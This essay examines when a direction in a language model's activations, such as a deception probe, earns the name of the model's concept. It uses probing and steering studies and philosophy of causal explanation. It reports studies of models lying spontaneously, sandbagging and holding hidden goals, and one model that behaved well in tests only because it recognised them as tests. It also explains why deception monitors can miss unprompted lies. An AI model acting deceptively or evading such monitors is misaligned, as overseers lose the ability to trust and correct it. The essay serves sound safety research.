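# Should interpretability demand invariance before calling a direction the model's concept?

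## What is being claimed when a direction is called the model's concept?

Interpretability researchers study what neural networks compute to produce their outputs. Much of their work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They often find a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers that tracks some property of the text, such as whether an answer is true or deceptive, and call it the model's concept of truth or deception. They disagree about what evidence should justify that name. Some want the direction to work the same way across contexts, some want a demonstration that changing it changes the model's behaviour, and some want both.

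### From activations to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that vector has 8,192 entries. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream of activations to a shared memory that each layer reads from and adds to, so an activation halfway through the stack holds results from earlier layers that later layers can use. A list of 8,192 numbers is also a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, which is why researchers talk about directions.

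The running example is Luikham's (2026) *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, which studies deception in that same model. Each prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about the fact. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive, by making something up (fabrication) or by leaving something out (omission). In the spontaneous setting, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but the prompt didn't tell it to, and a second language model sorted the answers into honest and deceptive. Luikham then recorded the activations on all these answers.

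In a two-dimensional example, the activations on honest answers form a cloud centered on (0, 0), and those on deceptive answers form a cloud centered on (3, 4). The difference in means is the deceptive mean minus the honest mean, which is an arrow from the center of the honest cloud to the center of the deceptive one. Its length is 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector d = (0.6, 0.8), the candidate "deception direction".

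Suppose a new answer has the activation a = (2, 1). Its position along the arrow is the dot product a·d = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. This is just below 2.5, the halfway mark between the clouds, so the answer counts as honest. Steering means adding a multiple of d while the model runs. Adding 3d moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4), level with the middle of the deceptive cloud, and the model continues from there. Ablation means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along d, here 2d, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). Almost any disturbance can change a model's output a little, so careful experiments include a control. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which looked for directions for empathy, compared ablating each one with ablating five random directions.

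A direction can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations. The usual choice is logistic regression, which finds weights w and an offset b so that the estimated probability of deception is σ(w·a + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The weight vector w need not point along d. If both clouds are long and thin and lie at a slant to d, the boundary that best separates them tilts, and w tilts with it. The same set of answers can therefore yield two candidate directions, even when the context stays the same.

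Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Luikham's probes reached 1.000 when fitted and tested on instructed deception, and 0.981 on spontaneous deception. Because AUROC measures only ranking, all the scores might rise together in a new context, which would leave AUROC unchanged but make an alarm with a fixed threshold useless.

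These methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people have meant at least three things by it. A concept might be a line in the space, so that the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". It might be whatever a linear probe can measure. Or it might be something one can change by adding a vector, without changing other concepts. Park and colleagues give definitions that connect these notions, and they found such directions for a variety of concepts in Meta's LLaMA-2. However, their formal treatment assumes that the output word reveals the value of the concept, as "queen" reveals female. Deception does not meet that condition, because whether "yes"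 is a lie depends on the question, the facts and the information the model has.

### Three claims about one direction

Suppose the two clouds of activations separate well and the arrow between them steers the model. The most modest conclusion is the detection claim, that deception can be read from this direction. A stronger one, the effect claim, is that changing the activations along this direction changes how the model behaves. The concept claim is that this direction is the model's concept of deception.

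A good AUROC on answers the probe has not seen supports the detection claim, but it leaves open what the probe has picked up, because fitting can use any feature that separates the two classes of examples. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for either language or gender could also pick up the other. Deception probes run the same risk. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common recipe in which the same factual statement follows either an honest or a dishonest system prompt (the text that sets the terms of a conversation), and logistic regression learns to predict from the activations which prompt was used. The recipe drops the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe cannot simply rely on whether the statement is true, but the probe still learns to predict which instruction preceded the statement.

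The claim that a direction has an effect needs an intervention and a control. Luikham took spontaneous scenarios in which the model fabricated, and subtracted a fabrication direction during the answer. A grading model judged that the direction from the instructed setting turned 96.6% of the answers honest, and the one from the spontaneous setting 86.2%. Random directions of the same size turned 35% honest on average. The sample was small, but the gap is large. Without the random directions, a reader would have attributed the whole effect to the fabrication direction, when any change of that size produces a good deal of it. A direction can also have an effect at a token where the signal is hard to read. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer starts, a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604, yet the directions taken from that token steered best.

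Most of what the concept claim adds to a detection claim comes from its small words. The word "the" suggests that there is one such direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) fitted a probe for deceptive arguments, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They counted about 20 directions that encode deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Each direction supports a detection claim. They can't each be the concept, although together they might span it.

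Calling a direction "the model's" suggests that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. Steering doesn't establish this, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026). A vector that reliably shifts behaviour may combine several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may depend on shortcuts that the model's ordinary computation never uses. Calling the direction a concept "of deception" means it has to cover lies told under pressure and misleading omissions as well as outright inventions, but presumably not fiction or honest mistakes.

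The detection claim and the effect claim together do not establish the concept claim. Suppose a direction is fitted on role-play in which the model plays characters who lie, but the direction actually tracks playing a part. It will separate the lying characters from the honest answers, and adding it will produce more lying characters, so both claims are true. The direction may still be no help with lies the model tells when it isn't playing a character.

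Yoo and Skapars (2026) report a result consistent with this account in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, though they did not test for it causally. Their role-play probe on a small Llama model reached an AUROC of only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A probe trained directly on the sandbagging examples reached 0.869, so the information was present but the role-play direction mostly failed to capture it.

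Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, ranking each claim and its method on a ladder from correlation through intervention to counterfactuals. Roughly half the claims could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad research, because verbs like "encodes" can be read as making either the weaker or the stronger claim.

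### Three meanings of "stable"

The role-play example suggests checking the direction in other contexts, such as a different topic, prompt format, language, or kind of lie. But "stable across contexts" can refer to three different checks, and papers do not always specify which.

Vector stability means that refitting the direction in the new context gives nearly the same vector. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, or 0.011 for n = 8,192, so even a modest cosine indicates more similarity than expected by chance. Detection transfer means that the old direction, without refitting, still separates deceptive from honest answers. Effect transfer means that steering with the old direction or ablating it still changes behaviour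 in the same way.

Luikham's two settings show all three to a degree. For directions computed on the answer tokens at layer 35, the cosine between instructed and spontaneous was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, far above chance but also far from 1. A probe fitted on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe fitted on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Steering, however, transferred better from instructed to spontaneous deception. The instructed direction raised the judged fabrication on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, whereas the spontaneous direction raised it only from 0 to 22.4 on prompts that asked for honesty.

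The checks can also disagree outright. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) added hints at wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and built vectors to make models mention the hint in their written reasoning. In Google's Gemma-3 12B, a vector built on one question set worked on the others although it pointed in a different direction from the vectors built on those sets, so the effect transferred without the vector being stable. The vector came from an early layer, which may be part of the reason. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets were moderately similar, but steering had almost no effect on two of the three sets.

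*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports another case in which the effects of steering were more consistent than the vectors themselves. Vectors trained on the same data with different prompt styles had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

Detection transfer is weak evidence when the new context closely resembles the old one. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted on lies about geography scored perfectly on lies about science and history, but the paper warns that the probe may have tracked the template the prompts shared.

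### Why the name matters

A deception probe could monitor a deployed model, with people reviewing the conversations that score high and paying little attention to those that score low. If the probe tracks instructions to lie, it will give low scores when the model lies without being told to, which is the case the monitor was built to catch. The label makes this worse, because a low "deception score" looks like evidence of honesty. A label such as "resembles our role-play lies" would at least prompt someone to ask about other kinds of lies.

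Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated an audit of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They trained small neural-network probes on lies that the models told under instruction. With the most data and the deepest access to the model, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on that kind of lie but 0.67 on kinds absent from their training data. On one of these new kinds, the probe for Llama 70B scored 0.49, no better than chance. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the system prompt's instruction to lie.

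Other results are more encouraging but also depend on context. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested a probe on eight models with hidden goals, asking each about its goal. The probe did better on all eight when the question came right after a task of the kind that triggers the hidden behaviour. For one model, the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.927. Probes in live products constantly face such shifts in context, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

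Researchers have also built probes for concepts other than deception. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built one for "evaluation awareness", the model's recognition that it is being tested. The probe was the difference in mean activations between prompts that openly say "this is a test" and prompts that describe the same situation without saying so. It was noisy and correlated only weakly with a second method, which turns activations into short verbal descriptions. Such weak agreement suggests that at least one of the two methods is a poor measure of evaluation awareness.

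### What should earn the name

One answer is to require stability. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) come close to this with their terminology in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They compared vectors that drive a model's performance on tasks such as giving antonyms with vectors that stay similar whether the task comes in English, in French or as multiple choice, and they call the stable ones "concept vectors". But a fixed vector may not be the right thing to look for. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) suggests that the relations among a concept's representations in different contexts may be what stays constant.

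Others put causal effect first. Sawant and Krejčí hold that finding information inside a model does not show how the model uses it, and that a hypothesis about an internal component must be validated against the model's behaviour, for example by intervention. On this view, a direction that is invariant but has no effect on behaviour is a weak candidate for the model's concept.

Joshi and colleagues want evidence of a stable and reusable causal variable before moving from "this vector steers" to "the model represents this". The vector's effects should transfer to other data and stay specific to the concept. Ideally, interventions on it should also combine with the rest of the model's computation as a causal account predicts.

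The remaining position is to judge a direction by its intended use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposes to judge methods by how well they do on concrete tasks that stand in for the real goal. Its leading example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector made from a single pair of prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They understood very little of the model's internals, but didn't need to for this purpose. The stand-in task does have to resemble the real one, however. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on the benchmark but miss strategic deception.

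## What do philosophers of explanation mean by invariance?

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, James Woodward (2000) says that a relationship explains something if it would stay stable when its cause changes in the right way. He calls this condition invariance. His account, which is influential in the philosophy of science, combines stability with causal effect, while some interpretability researchers put stability first and others put causal effect first.

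Many philosophers before Woodward held that every explanation must cite a law of nature, and that laws have no exceptions. Biology and economics have few generalisations like that, yet they do seem to explain things. To solve this problem, Woodward drops the requirement for laws. On his view, we explain an outcome by showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different.

Suppose a spring pulls back with 50 newtons of force for every metre of stretch. Someone who stretches it by 0.1 metres feels 5 newtons, and the rule also tells us that they would have felt 10 newtons at 0.2 metres. Another rule is that men who take birth control pills don't get pregnant. It has no exceptions, and it correctly predicts that Mr Jones, who takes the pills, won't get pregnant. But it doesn't explain why, since he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either.

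### What counts as an intervention

To find out what would have been different, we have to change the cause without disturbing anything else that matters. Woodward calls such a change an intervention and gives four conditions for it. In his example, the cause X is whether a patient takes a drug, and the effect Y is whether the patient recovers.

- **M1.** The intervention changes the value of X for that individual, and nothing else is responsible for the change. The patient takes the drug because the experimenter assigned it.
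- **M2.** According to the generalisation under test, this change in X should change Y. Otherwise the experiment has no bearing on it.
- **M3.** The intervention affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all. A trial breaks this condition if patients learn that they are getting the drug and recover because the news makes them hopeful.
- **M4.** The intervention does not correlate with other causes of Y. A trial breaks this one if the healthier patients end up in the group that gets the drug.

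An intervention on X may correlate with the steps by which X affects Y. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the experimenter's assignments will correlate with dead bacteria, as they should. A natural process can also meet all four conditions, so an intervention does not need an experimenter.

M1 tacitly requires that the same individual could have had a different value of X. Woodward suspects that nobody has a coherent idea of what changing a raven into a trout would involve. If so, it makes no sense to ask what an intervention on an animal's species would do.

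The conditions mention causes, so they can't define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this, but denies that the definition is viciously circular. One can judge whether something is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y, though one needs to know about other causal relationships, such as how the experimenter assigned the drug.

### The barometer

Suppose that in some region atmospheric pressure is the only cause of both storms and a barometer's reading, and the reading has no influence on the weather. Pressure is low on 20% of days, and storms and low readings occur on exactly those days. Someone who only watches can't distinguish this from a world in which low readings cause storms.

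Now suppose we set the dial to low or high each day according to a random number generator, and nail it in place. This meets the conditions on an intervention because the random numbers are independent of the pressure. Storms now occur on 20% of days whether the reading is low or high, so the correlation has disappeared. Lowering the pressure to lower the reading would have preserved the correlation, but it would violate M3, because pressure also affects storms by a route that bypasses the barometer.

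The example depends on the distinction between background changes, which affect factors that don't appear in a generalisation, and interventions, which change one of its variables. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it would still hold under at least some interventions on its variables. Its domain of invariance is the range of changes under which it holds.

Almost any generalization holds under some changes in background conditions. Another of Woodward's examples is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. This would still have been true if Mars had been elsewhere in the sky, but putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. The link between barometer and storm is much more useful than the fact about the coins, but it also breaks down when someone changes the barometer reading directly.

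### Why stability is not enough

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, used this distinction against Sandra Mitchell, who had proposed a different replacement for laws. Mitchell ranks generalisations by how stable their underlying conditions are across space and time. Her scale runs from the conservation of mass-energy to a fact about the coins in someone's pocket. Biological rules fall in between, and she holds that they are stable enough to be used for prediction, explanation and guiding interventions.

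Woodward's counterexample is the faint background radiation that fills the universe, which has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin in every region of space. Few regularities are more stable, but changing the radiation in one region would not change it in another. The temperatures match because every region got its radiation from the same early universe, so they are joint effects of a common cause, like the barometer reading and the storm.

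A relationship can also be invariant without being widespread. A rare kind of spring might obey its rule over a wide range of stretches. Mendel's law of segregation, which gives each copy of a gene an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg cell, has exceptions because some genes bias the process in their own favour. Biologists can still use the law to explain changes in populations that obey it. Woodward holds that whether a relationship explains a system's behaviour depends on what would happen under interventions on that system, whatever happens in other systems.

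This seems right for explanation. For prediction, Mitchell's kind of stability is often the useful one. A barometer that works in many places is useful to a sailor even though it has no effect on the weather.

A generalisation must hold under some interventions to explain anything, and above that threshold invariance comes in degrees. The spring's rule meets the threshold even though it fails when a pull is hard enough to deform or break the spring.

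Woodward takes another example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, the position of the gas pedal determines a car's top speed. The relationship no longer holds on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic cleans the spark plugs. Where it holds, it explains the car's speed, but only shallowly. Engineering principles that also cover hills and spark plugs give a deeper explanation.

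The engineering principles and the rule about the pedal are easy to compare, because nearly every change that would break the principles would also break the rule. Often, though, each of two generalizations holds under some changes that break the other, and someone has to decide which changes matter most. Woodward thinks each science settles this from experience. Physicists, for instance, expect their fundamental laws to still hold when the whole system is moved or rotated. Interpretability researchers have no comparable agreement on whether, for example, a change of language should count for more than a change of topic.

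### Three features of better causal claims

A claim can pass the intervention test and still be a poor explanation. In later work on biology, Woodward describes three features that help separate good causal claims from merely true ones.

Stability, in this later sense, is the extent to which a causal relationship would hold under different background conditions. Unlike Mitchell's notion, it covers conditions that never occur. It also differs from vector stability, which compares two fitted directions and requires no causal claim.

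Proportionality concerns how well the description of the cause fits the effect. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets of any shade pecks at a scarlet one. The scarlet color did make it peck, but "red" describes the cause better, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too.

Specificity has two meanings. It can mean fine control, as when a dimmer has a more specific influence on a lamp than an on-off switch does. It can also mean that a cause affects one thing and leaves most others alone.

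Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, make the case for stability. Suppose Mary has a gene that leads people to take risks, and yesterday she went bungee-jumping. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping holds only where people can afford it and live near somewhere that offers it. The claim that the gene causes risk-taking is more stable, because it holds wherever there are risks to take, and it seems to explain Mary's behaviour better. Blanchard and colleagues connect this to the purpose of explanations. People want causal knowledge they can use in different situations, and stable relationships hold in more of them.

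They also argue that "stability" conflates two virtues, breadth and guidance. The claim about risk-taking gains stability through breadth, since it holds in more circumstances. Other claims gain it through guidance, by specifying the circumstances in which they hold. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is unstable because only low-density cholesterol causes the disease. Adding "low-density" excludes the cases in which the claim would fail, without extending it to any new patients.

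A broader causal claim can be a less reliable guide to action. Suppose a treatment usually cures people with one variant of a gene. Among people with another variant, it cures some and harms others, and no practical test distinguishes the two groups. Restricting the claim to the first variant makes it a safer guide but leaves out some people whom the treatment would cure. Blanchard and colleagues say the better choice depends on the purpose. Someone whose deception probe works only on role-play faces a similar choice. They can look for a direction that covers more kinds of lie, or keep the one they have and label it "role-play only".

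### Does stability pick the right description?

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that proportionality and stability, even together, do not determine the right level of description. Woodward had used proportionality to justify preferring "red" to "scarlet" when explaining why a pigeon trained to peck at red targets pecks at a scarlet one. Franklin-Hall points out that this result depends on which colors are compared. If the only options are a scarlet target and a cyan one, the pigeon pecks exactly when the target is scarlet, so "scarlet" satisfies proportionality.

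Requiring the cause to cover every way the pecking might come about would block this, but such a cause reveals very little about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion. The pigeon might also peck when someone offers it food, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its brain, so the cause would be "red target or food or tickling or stimulation", and nobody explains things like that.

Franklin-Hall argues that favoring stable relationships does not rule out the lumped cause. Red targets work only in the light, and food might work only if moving air carries the smell. "Red" is more stable than the lumped cause as it stands, because it depends on just a few of these conditions and the lumped cause depends on all of them. But the conditions can be written into the lumped cause, as in "red target in good light, or food in moving air", and so on. The relationship is then perfectly stable, because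 nothing relevant is left in the background to change. She concludes that the theory needs some further limit on which variables may appear in an explanation. The limit might be metaphysical, such as requiring variables to pick out natural properties, or it might reflect human interests and abilities.

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) concedes the point about scarlet and cyan and revises his definition. Other things being equal, the better claim is now the one that shows more fully how the effect depends on its causes. A claim that contrasts only scarlet with cyan leaves out all the other colors, so the claim about "red" is better.

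He rejects the lumped cause because it merges variables that can vary separately. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon or not, whatever the color of the target. A blindfold would break the link between red targets and pecking but leave the link between tickling and pecking intact. To represent that difference, a diagram needs a separate arrow for each cause instead of a single arrow from the lump.

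Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends the same verdict by asking which interventions would have changed the outcome. If the pigeon pecked because the target was red, changing only the color would have prevented the pecking. The lumped explanation doesn't support that conclusion, because it leaves open the possibility that somebody tickled the pigeon, in which case changing the color would have made no difference.

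Both replies succeed against the simple lump. They extend fairly naturally to the monstrous version, because light and color can vary separately there too. But they rely on added rules about variables and the purpose of explanation, so Franklin-Hall is right that stability alone doesn't determine the level of description.

Her trick has a counterpart in interpretability. Someone could train a classifier on every known kind of lie and get a "deception score" that holds across all of them, even if the model processes each kind differently. Woodward's reasoning suggests checking whether a researcher can disable the signal for role-play lies while leaving the signal for sandbagging intact. If so, the score combines separate variables.

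Woodward also explains when a coarse description is good enough. Given that the target is red, changing its exact shade makes no further difference to the pecking, so he calls the shade conditionally irrelevant. In roughly the same way, given the temperature and other large-scale properties of a gas, its large-scale behaviour hardly depends on what each molecule is doing. He holds that a coarse explanation is no worse than a fine one when the finer details are irrelevant in this sense, but that there may be no good coarse explanation when they are relevant.

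### From the barometer to a direction

A direction in a language model is part of two causal relationships. A concept in the text affects the activations, and the activations affect what the model does next. Each relationship has its own cause, so each needs its own intervention.

In the relationship from text to activation, the cause is whether a statement is deceptive and the effect is the activation's position along the direction, a·d. The intervention therefore has to change the text. For example, a story could describe a used car that either has or hasn't been in a crash, and a seller who knows which and tells a buyer either that it has or that it hasn't. Two of the four combinations are lies, and lying doesn't correlate with the crash or with the seller's words, so a direction that only tracks talk of crashes won't separate the lies from the true statements. But the two lies are also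 the only false statements, so separating deception from falsehood requires additional versions in which the seller is honestly mistaken.

A good deception probe should respond to deception as a barometer responds to air pressure, so that changing the deception changes the score. A bad probe's score may only correlate with deception, as a barometer's reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both. For example, an instruction to lie could cause both the lie and the high score, which Goyal and colleagues suspected had partly happened with their probes. Testing such a probe on new topics changes only the background, so the probe will keep passing as long as the instruction accompanies every lie. To expose the problem, the tests must include lies told without the instruction, or cases where the model is instructed to lie but doesn't.

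In this first relationship, the direction doesn't have to influence behaviour. A barometer measures pressure even though fixing its dial in place doesn't change the pressure.

When activation is taken to cause behaviour, the cause is the activation's position along the direction, and steering or ablation plays the role of the nail. If the model behaves just as it did before, the direction is only a gauge for that behaviour. If its behaviour changes as predicted, the relationship meets Woodward's minimum, provided that the edit satisfies M1 to M4, which is open to dispute. To meet that minimum, the effect can be confined to one context and a limited range of steering strengths, and refitting certainly need not produce the same vector. Transfer to other contexts would make the explanation deeper, but without it the researcher should at least state where the effect holds.

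Conditional irrelevance would be a much harder test. If one direction carried everything about an activation that matters for deceptive behaviour, then changing the activation in any other dimension, with a·d held fixed, would make no difference to whether the model deceives. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has 8,191 of those other dimensions. Boxo and colleagues found many separate deception directions, which makes it doubtful that any one of them would pass.

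## When does a stable prediction point to a cause?

Woodward's test requires an intervention on the supposed cause. Often researchers can't intervene, or conditions change and they don't know which variables were affected. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the same idea in reverse. If causal relationships hold when conditions change, a researcher can collect data under several conditions, look for predictions that stay the same, and infer causes from them.

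Even if a probe finds a direction that predicts deception equally well in every context, the method's proven guarantee does not support the inference that this direction is part of what makes the model deceive.

### How invariant causal prediction works

The method takes a target Y and a list of candidate predictors, measured in several environments, which are settings whose data follow different distributions. In one application, Peters and colleagues used the activity of one yeast gene as the target and that of other genes as predictors. The first environment was 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the second was samples from strains that each lacked one gene. The method didn't use information about which gene each strain lacked, but Peters and colleagues excluded any strain that lacked the target gene.

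Peters and colleagues assume that some set of predictors, S*, has a fixed relationship to the target, Y. In every environment, Y equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors in S* plus noise. The weights and the distribution of the noise are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of the predictors in S*. The predictors themselves may change in any way. They prove that in a linear causal model the direct causes of Y form such a set, as long as nothing intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

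Nobody knows S* in advance, so the method tests every subset of the predictors, including the empty one. It rejects a subset if the best weights or the remaining errors differ between environments by more than chance would explain. It then returns the predictors that appear in every accepted subset.

Suppose X1 causes Y and Y causes X2:

Y = X1 + noise of variance 1

X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

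The variance of X1 is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and nothing else changes. The slope for predicting Y from X2 is their covariance divided by the variance of X2. In the first environment, Y has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and X2 has variance 3. Their covariance is 2, because X2 is Y plus independent noise, so the slope is 2/3. In the second environment, the same calculation gives 5/6.

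| Predictors | Best prediction, first environment | Best prediction, second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean of Y, error variance 2 | Mean of Y, error variance 5 | Reject |
| X1 | X1, error variance 1 | X1, error variance 1 | Accept |
| X2 | 2/3 X2, error variance 2/3 | 5/6 X2, error variance 5/6 | Reject |
| X1 and X2 | ½ X1 + ½ X2, error variance ½ | ½ X1 + ½ X2, error variance ½ | Accept |

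The last row may be surprising, since X2 is an effect of Y. The difference X2 − X1 is the sum of the two noise terms, which have equal variance, so the best guess for Y is X1 plus half of the difference, however widely X1 varies. The prediction from both variables is therefore perfectly stable and more accurate than the prediction from X1 alone, even though changing X2 by hand would not change Y.

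The intersection of {X1} and {X1, X2} is {X1}, which is correct. A third environment could also have exposed the problem. If the noise in X2 had variance 4 there, the best weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the method would reject {X1, X2}.

### What the guarantee covers

If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, every predictor in the answer belongs to S*. This is because the answer is the intersection of the accepted subsets, so it can include a predictor outside S* only if the method rejects S*. The guarantee therefore holds no matter how many other subsets are tested.

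This protects against false causes but not missed ones. With a single environment, the empty subset passes and the answer is empty. The answer is also empty when two accepted subsets have no member in common. If two instruments both measured X1 almost perfectly, either would pass alone, and the method would name neither. The many deception directions that Boxo and colleagues found could have the same problem. If several predicted equally well and equally stably, the method would name none of them.

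Peters and colleagues compared their cautious method with others in 100 simulated scenarios. It kept false inclusions at or below 5%, while the error rates of competing methods reached 40% or more. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

We can recover all the direct causes only if the environments differ in the right ways. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that intervening on each predictor separately is enough, either by fixing it at a value other than its usual mean or by changing its noise. A single extra environment is also enough if it changes the noise of all the predictors at once. In some causal structures, one intervention on one cause is enough. The worked example is the simplest such case, because X1 is the only direct cause and the second environment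 changes its variance. Intervening on an effect of Y can only rule out that effect as a direct cause.

A researcher may also split one dataset into environments, but not by Y or by anything Y influences. Chat logs could be split by topic, for example, but not by whether the user later complained of being misled.

For language models, *Against All Likelihood* (2026) proposes treating the context of a question, such as a persona, a framing or a language, as an environment. It notes that no rule determines in advance which contexts are admissible. This is a serious gap, because the guarantee that a stable prediction points to a cause requires environments that do not alter the target's own mechanism. For example, telling a model to play a con artist changes how often it deceives, so that persona is not an admissible environment when deception is the target.

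### A probe may read only a symptom

A probe predicts a label from a model's activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception. The probes differ mostly in their training data, such as true and false statements about cities or replies labelled honest or deceptive.

In such data the activations don't cause the label. When the label records whether the system prompt told the model to lie, the instruction comes first and influences the activations. When a second model grades a finished answer, as in Luikham's spontaneous setting, the answer's text produces both the grade and the activations that the probe reads. In both cases, invariant causal prediction should return the empty set, because it looks for direct causes of the label.

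With balanced data, the method would identify no causes. If half the answers are deceptive in every context, the label has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty subset passes the invariance test and the intersection of all passing subsets is empty. A stable prediction can be mistaken for a cause when researchers skip the search over subsets and check only whether one probe predicts equally well in each context. A probe may well pass that check because deceptive text may affect the activations in the same way each time. The probe would then detect a reliable symptom of deception, and changing the symptom need not change the deception itself.

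More data of the same kind would not settle the direction of causation. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which the label generates the features. The stable features have mean μ for one class and −μ for the other, with variance σ². The best predictor from those features is then the same logistic regression in every environment, with weights 2μ/σ². Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that one could equally describe the features as causing the label, because the data would look the same either way.

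### When the base rate changes

Requiring a stable prediction can also be too strict, because the probability of deception at a given score depends on how common deception is. In the earlier example with two clouds of activations, a score of 2.5 lay halfway between the honest and deceptive means. If the clouds have the same shape and spread, both classes are equally likely to give that score, so the probability of deception equals its base rate. This is 50% in a balanced test set and 1% in a setting where one answer in a hundred is deceptive. If deceptive answers are 99 times as likely as honest ones to give some other score, that score means a 99% probability of deception in the first setting and 50% in the second.

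The representation is the same in both settings. What changed is how often deception occurs, which for invariant causal prediction counts as a forbidden intervention on the target. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, derive the general result from Bayes' rule:

P(label | features) = P(features | label) × P(label) / P(features)

When the label causes the features, P(features | label) may stay fixed across environments, but P(label | features) generally changes with the label's base rate, so no single predictor can be best in every environment.

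For a probe, it therefore makes more sense to compare the scores of deceptive answers across contexts, and to compare those of honest answers separately. AUROC depends only on these two distributions, so a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect it. But the base rate does affect how likely an answer with a given score is to be deceptive. A monitor that flags answers with more than a 50% probability of deception therefore needs a much higher score threshold where deception is rare.

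### Taking behaviour as the target

Invariant causal prediction looks more suitable when the target is what the model does next. Activations at the last token of a prompt come before the answer, so they can help cause a lie in it. But the method has a different problem in this case.

The later layers compute the output from the activations at a given layer, using the same weights in every context. The complete activations at that layer, for all the tokens so far, therefore determine the next-token probabilities in the same way whether the prompt is a role-play or a business email. As a set, they are invariant predictors by construction, so we would learn nothing about deception from finding that they predict behaviour stably.

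If the projection a·d alone determines how likely the model is to lie, answers that start from the same a·d should be equally likely to be lies in every context. Suppose that at a·d = 2 the model lies 90% of the time when another part of the activation represents role-play, and 10% of the time otherwise. In a context where half of these cases are role-play, it lies 50% of the time. Where a tenth of them are, it lies 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18% of the time. The difference shows that d leaves out something relevant to lying.

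If role-play made up half of the cases in both contexts, however, the rate would be 50% in both and d would pass. So a failure is strong evidence that the projection is incomplete, but the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how varied the contexts are. Even in varied contexts, d could pass because it merely correlates with the direction the later layers use. Searching over subsets of the activation's entries doesn't solve this either, because an activation with 8,192 entries has 2^8,192 subsets, and a concept need not correspond to any of them.

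*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) intervenes on a component of the activations that stays stable when a text is paraphrased. Swapping this component between texts with different meanings changed the model's output probabilities a lot, which is evidence that the component affects the output. Swapping it between paraphrases changed them hardly at all, which is roughly what one would expect if the component is nearly the same in all the paraphrases. Showing that the component is enough on its own would require the test of conditional irrelevance, which replaces the rest of the activations with those from a text of different meaning. Even passing that test would not show that a single direction is enough, because the component is a whole subspace.

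### Learning what stays invariant

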